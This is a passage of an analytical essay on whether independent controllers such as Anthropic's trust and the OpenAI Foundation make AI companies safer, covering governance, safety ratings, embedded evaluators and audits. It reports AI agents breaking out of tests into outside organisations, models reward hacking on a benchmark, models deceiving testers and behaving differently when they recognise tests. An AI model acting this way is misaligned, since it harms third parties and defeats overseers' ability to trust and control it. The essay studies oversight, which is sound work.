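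The listing changed who can use the override. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The employees vote through another new kind of stock, Class E, which has no economic value and can be voted only on certain matters. An employee's share of these votes depends almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

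Employees who have pledged most of their shares to charity gain less personally when the share price rises, so they have a smaller financial conflict than colleagues who kept all of theirs. But they may still want their chosen charities to receive as much as possible, which would give them a milder version of the OpenAI Foundation's conflict. They also work for the founders, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed the chief executive against the board.

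A power that began as a safeguard for investors is therefore now held largely by insiders. If the Class F share counts in such a vote, outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. This protects the trust from a hedge fund that wants faster releases. It does not protect the trust when the founders themselves want to release something the trustees think unsafe, which is a case the trust was partly designed for.

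Anthropic's founders and staff may be less likely today than ordinary investors to abandon the mission, as the company's defenders can argue. The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and they have staked their reputations on safety. But this argument depends on these particular people, and the structure must also work if some of them change their minds.

The balance will shift once most of the founders have gone. The Class F and Class E shares will then expire, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company. The board will also divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. This makes a hostile takeover harder, since a buyer would need at least two elections to win a majority. It could also slow down the trustees, unless they can remove their own directors mid-term.

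Thezvi therefore thinks the trust will be strongest after the founders leave, which he expects to happen well after the period Anthropic considers most dangerous. If AI systems become powerful within a few years, as the company expects, the founders will probably still be in charge when it has to make the hardest decisions.

### Money and computing power

The listing also changed the informal pressures on Anthropic's controllers. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, about a third above the offer price.

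Anthropic's structure evidently did not keep investors away, although one worry about independent controllers is that they deter investment. Investors may have decided that careful governance is good for the business in the long run, or that the trust would never cost them much. Paul Abrahimzadeh, an investor at 1789 Capital, suggested a simpler explanation: "You have to own it. The question is at what price?"

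Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the sale, so no single investor can now threaten to leave it short of money next month. It is no longer in the position of the startup in Weiss's example, which must release a product without its safety feature or close.

Anthropic's contracts create a different pressure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion of the total due within a year. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic must pay for most of its cloud contracts whether or not it uses the computers. A pause in training or sales would reduce the company's income without reducing these bills. It could afford a pause of some months from its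 cash, but a pause of several years might ruin it.

Amazon and Google are both shareholders in Anthropic and suppliers to it. Each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic has agreed to buy over $100 billion of cloud computing from each. Their shares carry almost no votes, so neither can elect directors. Microsoft also had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023.

### What the controllers are known to have done

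The public knows much more about these bodies' powers than about how they have used them. The trust's best-documented acts are appointments. It put Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, on Anthropic's board in 2025 and Narasimhan in 2026, and it recruited its own new members. These choices have probably influenced the company, because directors approve its major policies, but no one can compare these directors with the ones the founders would have chosen.

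OpenAI's committee began overseeing releases before the restructuring. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a model until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

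There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Executives might be less frank with a committee that published its discussions, and a public account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. But confidentiality also means that outsiders can't tell whether a committee has improved every release or just approved everything put in front of it.

Anthropic's most disputed safety decision of 2026 shows how much remains unknown. In February the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its most capable models. It dropped its commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not make a model acceptably safe. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, includes the change in a list of complaints against the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

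Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve any changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to comment, but they could not forbid the change. They may have objected and been overruled, or they may have agreed that it was pointless for one company to stop while others went on. Their advice is not on the public record, so there is no public evidence for blaming the trust for the decision or for citing the trust as a check on it.

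The same is true of the change to the trust's powers. Under the original design, Anthropic could reduce those powers only with the trustees' agreement or through the stockholders' override. It is unclear from news accounts of the listing which happened. If the trustees agreed, they may have thought the founders safer partners than public shareholders. If they did not, stockholders have already used the override against them. Either answer would be better evidence of how much control the trust has than any of its appointments.

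Dario Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that had been costly for Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering dangerous biological information, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US Department of War. The department had told Anthropic to remove limits on the military use of its models or lose a $200 million contract. thezvi, who is often critical of the company, agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

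The list is evidence that the founders sometimes give up money for safety or principle, but not that the trust works. Amodei presents these decisions as the company's choices, and no public account describes what the trustees contributed. If the founders would have made the same decisions without the trust, it added nothing in those cases. It could still matter if they later became unwilling to make such decisions.

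On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as necessary to be confident they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The prospectus is more cautious. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the development of more powerful systems only if the rest of the industry does too.

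The two statements are consistent if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular unsafe model but not fall behind in general. They conflict if making a model safe requires waiting longer than rivals do. The trustees could reasonably ask him which he meant, and could choose directors who would hold him to his answer. Neither they nor the public can legally enforce a promise made in a speech.

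In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. In September, after a further security incident, it paused more of its work on its most capable models. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. The reports attribute these decisions to the companies and don't specify whether OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees ordered them, urged them or only heard about them afterwards.

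## Are AI companies with independent controllers safer than the rest?

The controllers of OpenAI and Anthropic make most decisions in private, but outsiders can compare the two companies with rivals that have no such controllers. OpenAI and Anthropic score higher than these rivals in most recent safety ratings, but their lead over Google DeepMind is small, and their controllers are only one possible reason for it.

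### Who controls the five companies

| Company | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director |
| Anthropic | The trust, which elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth, together with the founders |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's listed parent company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its founder |

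These categories are less distinct than they look. The OpenAI Foundation's financial interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Anthropic's founders partly control the company, and their special share expires only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). xAI is now called SpaceXAI (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), but most ratings still use the old name.

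Google DeepMind might have had an independent controller. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and its founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, reportedly because they thought no single corporation should control such a powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

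### What the ratings measure

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and answers to a questionnaire, which xAI did not return. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

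| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in late 2025 | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans for preventing a very capable AI system from causing a catastrophe. The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, all scored below 0.9 overall.

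The two companies with independent controllers came first and second. But OpenAI scored only 0.27 more than Google DeepMind, which has no such controller, while Google DeepMind scored 0.69 more than Meta. Meta scored twice as high as xAI, although founders control both companies. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. Meta has since risen to fourth and xAI has fallen to seventh, but Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge throughout, so something other than the type of control must explain the change.

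The index is also partly circular as a test of independent control. One of its four governance indicators is "company structure and mandate", so a company may score higher just for having an independent controller. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, because the order stays the same without the governance area, though Anthropic's lead shrinks. If the six areas count equally, the published grades average 2.55 for Anthropic, 2.10 for OpenAI and 1.95 for Google DeepMind. Without governance, the averages are 2.46, 2.12 and 2.00.

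Circularity is a bigger problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from SaferAI, scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with only 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

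Governance was one of the study's four subjects, and the governance criteria included board oversight and a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such an executive, while the median company scored zero. A company can earn that score by having the post on paper, even if the executive has never stopped anything. Any credit for Anthropic's trust would be circular in the same way, because it would show that the trust exists but not that it works. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed companies' commitments, which may differ from their practice.

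The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain dangers. The four include every type of control in the comparison except xAI's combination of founder control and a failing grade. Independent controllers therefore did not prevent this retreat, which also took place at companies without them. The reviewers attributed some of the new conditions on the pledges to what competitors might do, a pressure all four companies face.

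### How the models behave

Policies and governance are indirect evidence of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index does not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A newer project by the startup Gray Swan tests the models themselves on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

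One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without really doing the task. The results across 25 scenarios seem to favour independent control:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

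However, Google's models did best on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model is reading. Attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. The reward-hacking comparison may also be unfair to Google, because Flash is its line of faster, cheaper models.

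OpenAI's model came first in Gray Swan's test, but the two companies are linked. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at OpenAI. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and nothing suggests that Kolter influenced OpenAI's result. Still, it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

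### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions such as running software) also entered other organisations' systems without permission while their developers were testing them. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

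Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back as far as April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

These cases show that a company can have an independent controller and still lose control of its agents. They don't show whether the company would have had more incidents without one. It is also unclear how to count incidents. OpenAI's attack could count as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving, and Anthropic's first announcement could count as one testing failure or three break-ins.

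A company's total also depends on how much it tests, how well it monitors the tests and how much it tells the public. A hypothetical example shows how much these differences can distort a comparison.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of agents | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of tests in which an agent breaks out | 1% | 5% |
| Actual break-outs | 10 | 10 |
| Break-outs the company detects | 9 | 4 |
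| Break-outs it discloses | 9 | 2 |

Company A reports more than four times as many incidents, although each of its tests is only one-fifth as dangerous. Dividing the reports by the number of tests would help, but the two companies would still look almost equal, at 0.9% and 1%. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many break-outs each company missed or chose not to report.

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic took until the end of July to disclose breaches that had begun in April. A company that never looked for such breaches, or whose victims never noticed them, would have a cleaner record than OpenAI or Anthropic.

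If independent controllers made companies more open, they could increase the number of reported incidents while reducing the actual number. They would deserve credit for that, but no one has publicly reported that OpenAI's or Anthropic's controllers insisted on these disclosures.

### Why control is hard to isolate

Five companies are too few for a statistical test. If their order in the safety index were random, the two with independent controllers would take the first two places one time in ten. The two cases are also connected, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and brought ideas about safety with them.

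Founders who worry about AI are more likely to hire safety researchers, publish their tests and give power to an independent body. Their companies could therefore score well on safety even if that body never did anything. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the founders' attitudes influence which companies end up with independent controllers.

Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic chose its structure deliberately, whereas OpenAI's came from its origins as a nonprofit. The selection effect remains, though, since OpenAI's founders chose to be a nonprofit partly out of concern for safety. OpenAI may now be a better test, because state regulation made it hard to reduce its controllers' power in 2025. If OpenAI's leaders now want such control less than its founders did, its future record could show what controllers achieve at a less willing company.

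Google DeepMind does not have an independent structure, although its founders wanted one. Its score is much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, which suggests that the founders' aims, or the staff they attracted, may matter more than who legally controls the company. But this is only one case, and the score may have other explanations. Google can afford a large safety team, and an AI scandal could damage its enormous existing business.

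Google DeepMind's lack of an independent controller could still matter in a crisis. According to the safety index's recommendations, it is unclear which internal body there could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Ratings collected in ordinary times cannot show how often a company would need such a body, or whether the body would use its power.

Comparing each company with its own past would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C after its restructuring, but the drop is small, and the institute had added two indicators. Anthropic's listing in November 2026, which gave its founders more power, came after the index's evidence cutoff. Researchers could use later editions to compare Anthropic before and after the change, but the listing also brought it public shareholders and a lot of money, either of which might affect safety.

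### What rivals do with a forgone opportunity

Even if independent control makes one company safer, it may not make the public much safer. Fried and Reiter argue that controllers at one or two AI companies will do society little good, because "unguarded" rivals will "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that the careful companies give up.

Military work shows how this could happen. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in 2026 after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, but the Pentagon could ask other suppliers. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had by then relaxed their earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships.

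The benefit of a refusal depends on how much of the business rivals take and how careful they are. Suppose a company withholds a product that would have done 100 units of harm, and rivals win 80% of its customers. Total harm falls by 20 units if the rivals' products are equally dangerous, but rises by 20 if they are 50% more dangerous.

The effect is different for a catastrophe that any one company could cause. Imagine five companies that each have a 2% chance of causing one, independently of the others. The table shows what happens if one of them becomes perfectly safe.

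| Response of the other four companies | Risk at each of them | Total risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five changes | 2% | 9.6% |
| They carry on as before | 2% | 7.8% |
| They take more risks to win its business | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| They copy some of its precautions | 1.5% | 5.9% |

Making one company perfectly safe reduces total risk by less than two percentage points. A small increase in its rivals' risk cancels that benefit, and a small decrease does as much good as the company's own caution. A careful company's effect on its competitors can therefore matter more than its own safety.

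AI executives appear to accept a version of Fried and Reiter's argument. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each company wants competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time, and that none has promised to go first. The proposals also don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. thezvi adds that Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own research.

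Executives may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but they also have a financial reason to believe it, since it excuses them from giving up revenue. A controller without a financial stake could check whether rivals really would take the company's place. If the company were six months ahead, for example, no rival could immediately release an equally capable model, so withholding its own would give software makers time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit.

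### Lost money and staff

Weiss argues that unusual structures may put off investors and skilled staff, and that the resulting loss of useful technology to society could outweigh any gain in safety. He thinks the drawbacks are too great for most AI startups to bear.

Anthropic's finances are the strongest evidence on the other side. The company had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to prospectus passages that thezvi quotes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale. Google put in about $10 billion of this, and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion.

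But Weiss is writing about most startups, and Anthropic is one of the most successful in history. Investors may accept terms from Anthropic that they would refuse from an unknown company with the same structure. Companies that failed to raise money because of an independent controller, or avoided having one for fear of failing, don't appear in any list of successful fundraisings. Anthropic's investors also have an override, and Fried and Reiter suggest that the company may have added it because of the risk that independent controllers pose to investors. They predict that few companies will choose controllers whom investors can't remove.

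Shareholders often accept having little power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, an arrangement that usually leaves founders with most of the votes. Technology companies that listed with this arrangement since 1980 have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But these shareholders gave up votes to founders who also wanted the share price to rise. They might pay less for shares if the same votes went to someone with a duty to forgo profit.

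There is less evidence about staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so its trust has not prevented it from hiring. But the trust does not limit what employees can earn from their shares. OpenAI's old profit caps did, so they would have been a better test of whether talented people accept less money for a mission. Some researchers may prefer a company with strong safety commitments, and an independent controller could help to recruit them.

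Weiss's objection and Fried and Reiter's cannot both apply fully to the same product. If rivals supply everything that a careful company gives up, and their products are similar, society loses no useful technology but avoids no harm. The less they supply, the more benefits society loses and the more harm it avoids. The worst result would be if rivals copied the dangerous products and neglected the useful ones, for instance because the useful ones were less profitable.

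### Setting norms and supporting regulation

A leading company can also influence its rivals for the better. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to claim that the commitment is impractical. They also cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

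Safety frameworks seem to have spread in this way. Anthropic voluntarily published one in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year, and 12 companies had done so by the time of the SaferAI study. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, including competitors that might never have done so voluntarily. It can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. European rules also refer to these frameworks.

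Anthropic may have helped start this process, but at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, governments also pressed companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic's trust is even harder to credit with the change, because the company had only just announced the trust when it published its first framework, and the founders might have written the same document without trustees.

Companies can also copy one another in weakening their safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards. If one company releases a model with weaker safeguards, a rival can do the same and truthfully say it has added little to the existing danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have built a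 durable replacement.

An independent controller does not guarantee that a company will support such a replacement. The safety index's reviewers thought that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary, yet the index recommends that it align its policy positions with its safety commitments. OpenAI's Foundation could press for this change, which matters because lobbying against a safety law can do more harm than releasing one faulty product.

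Governments can also act against several companies at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Officials, like trustees, can make mistakes and may suspend a safe model. But when a government restricts every company that reaches a certain level of capability, a careful company no longer has to choose between accepting a danger and losing business to a rival.

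## Can independent controllers be given the knowledge they lack?

Independent controllers need expertise to ask the right question about a model, information to answer it, and power to act on the answer. Most proposed remedies supply only one or two of these. In the earlier example, executives reported that a model had passed more than 90% of its 40 safety tests, but left out that all three failures involved attempts to deceive the testers. Suppose the executives now plan to release the model on Friday.

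### Experts on the board

A controller with expertise in AI safety would know to question that summary, but expertise would not help with a test that the executives never mention.

Such people are also hard to find. Nyer (2023), in *Structuring Corporations for Safety from Technology, and Ourselves*, describes this difficulty at Momentum, a startup whose customers are nonprofits. Momentum wanted trustees who were experts in AI, owned no equity and ideally worked on AI safety as their main job. Because few experts will donate their time, Nyer suggests that one trust could govern many businesses.

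A shared trust would suit startups that use AI in similar ways, since the trustees could apply what they learned at one company to the next. It would work less well for companies building the most advanced systems, which face newer risks and guard their research from one another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators who work inside one laboratory from also working at another. The laboratories would presumably object even more to sharing trustees.

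### A right to the evidence

A legal right of access to documents and staff would let controllers demand the full test results and question the engineers who ran the tests. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee already has part of this right. Controllers also need advance notice of the company's plans. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned.

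Controllers may also receive more evidence than they can read. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Trustees who meet a few times a year would struggle even more with the same material.

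A model's behaviour during testing can make the evidence misleading. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories. Sentencing software is hard to check mainly because its makers keep it secret, so disclosure would solve much of the problem. But the most advanced models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model and its training records doesn't remove that difficulty. In the example, the model may have passed some of the other 37 tests only because it recognised them as tests.

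Rost rated all six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The most advanced systems also have the weakest institutions overseeing them, which could explain the same results. Still, controllers who obtain every document should not assume they know how the model will behave after release.

### Staff and internal auditors

Controllers could hire their own technical staff to read the records of the three failed tests and advise whether the failures should delay the release. Full-time staff would add expertise and information, and would have the time that part-time trustees lack. But their advice is independent only if the executives do not control their pay or careers. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money to employ such a team. Anthropic's trust receives no income from its single share, so the company would presumably have to pay for one.

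Internal auditors are employees who check whether their company's procedures work and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Schuett and colleagues say that internal auditors can be the independent ally that part-time directors need inside the company. In the example, the auditors would check whether staff had run every test that company policy required and whether the summary for the board matched the results. They might not judge the model itself.

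That would catch the misleading figure of 90%, but not a danger that the company's policy had never asked anyone to test for. Teams could also assess risks less thoroughly if they expect auditors to do it, as Schuett and colleagues warn may happen with ethics boards.

### Warnings from employees

Suppose the company had planned a 41st test and cancelled it because the engineers expected the model to fail. There might be no written record of the reason, but several employees would know it. A protected channel would let them tell the controllers without going through their managers.

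Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board could be a trusted contact for employees who may fear dismissal if they report a serious flaw. Staff would have to know about this channel and trust it, and at least one board member would need relevant experience. Controllers would also need enough expertise to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding or a grudge, since some warnings will be false alarms.

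In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive information (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. All three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they acted within the company's norms and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

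Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Employees can become more cautious without knowing either, because they can see that they might lose their jobs over contact with evaluators and may not know where the limits are. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the dismissals were justified.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but the episode does show a weakness in relying on the committee to protect staff. The committee's power to halt a release does not obviously let it stop managers from firing the person who warned it.

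### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators instead work inside the company while it trains a model and uses it internally. In the example, they could have run their own deception tests months before the planned release. They would add expertise and information but couldn't stop the release themselves.

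Outside testing had wide support well before 2026. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported that 98% of the 51 experts who answered its survey wanted leading laboratories to submit their models to third-party audits. The survey did not settle who should choose the auditors or what they could publish, which became the main disputes after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed evaluators.

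In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table lists their work at OpenAI and some of the limits on it.

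| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | A team of six for four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that only OpenAI uses |
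| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If employees who lack prior approval contact Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to interview more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

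Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators but has not met Altman's pledge. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a rule that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee's account of the cancelled 41st test might therefore reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

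Anthropic's claim of broader access deserves the same scrutiny because it is the company's own description. Two people told Reuters that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports.

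Restrictions on what evaluators can publish would matter less for safety decisions if the controllers saw the full findings. The evaluator Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The findings will therefore reach people who can halt a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

Even then, the findings must arrive in time. An evaluator who reports after six weeks cannot help with a release this Friday unless the company agrees to wait. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions. A company could promise not to release a model until the controllers had received the evaluators' report, but none of the published terms described here include such a promise.

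### The White House accord and mandatory audits

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
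- an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Together these measures would provide several of the remedies and extend them to companies without independent controllers. On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting them in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January 2027.

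The accord is voluntary and specifies no common auditor or testing method, so a company could hire an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise. An independent board committee is also not the same as an independent controller. Its members may own shares, and at Meta they would sit on a board that Mark Zuckerberg controls through his votes. The committee may learn a lot and still lack the power to insist on a delay.

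Illinois will make audits compulsory from 2028. A legal duty is harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Controllers will learn most from compulsory audits if the auditors examine how models behave as well as whether the company has followed its written procedures.

### The dilemma of closeness

Most of these remedies bring controllers, or people working for them, closer to the company's staff. Outsiders learn more about the company through frequent contact, but it can also lead them to adopt the staff's assumptions, value their friendship, or avoid a dispute that might end their access.

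In the 100-product example, a controller with a veto and a 20% error rate achieved a total of 520. Suppose closer contact lets the controller recognise 95% of the good products, but also makes the controller trust the founder more and so approve some of the ten harmful ones. Closer contact still raises the total if the controller approves fewer than four of the ten. If each harmful product did 600 of damage instead of 60, closer contact would raise the total only if the controller approved no more than two. A controller who oversees dangerous models should therefore tolerate a smaller increase in trust for the same gain in information.

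Few people can evaluate advanced AI, so it is difficult to keep evaluators at a distance from the companies they assess. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed employees, helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses. Mowshowitz cites press reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before Anthropic gave it wider access. These connections don't show that any evaluator is biased, and some of them explain why the evaluators are competent.

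An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Transluce, for example, expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access. It refuses payment, which makes it less dependent on OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs. Organisations without generous donors find it harder to refuse payment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

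Controllers could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators themselves and deciding whether to reappoint them, which would give evaluators more reason to satisfy the controllers than to satisfy the executives. Anthropic's trustees already have a limited say of this kind over outside reviews of its risk reports. At OpenAI, the company must approve the members of Transluce's team. It is reasonable to check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but the Foundation's committee could do that instead of the company.

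Another safeguard is to let the technical staff become close to the company while the controllers keep their distance. The staff would work beside the engineers, and the controllers would hear both sides before deciding. Rotating the staff would limit their loyalty to the company, though each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

### How much should controllers decide?

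Controllers can also reduce what they need to know by deciding less.

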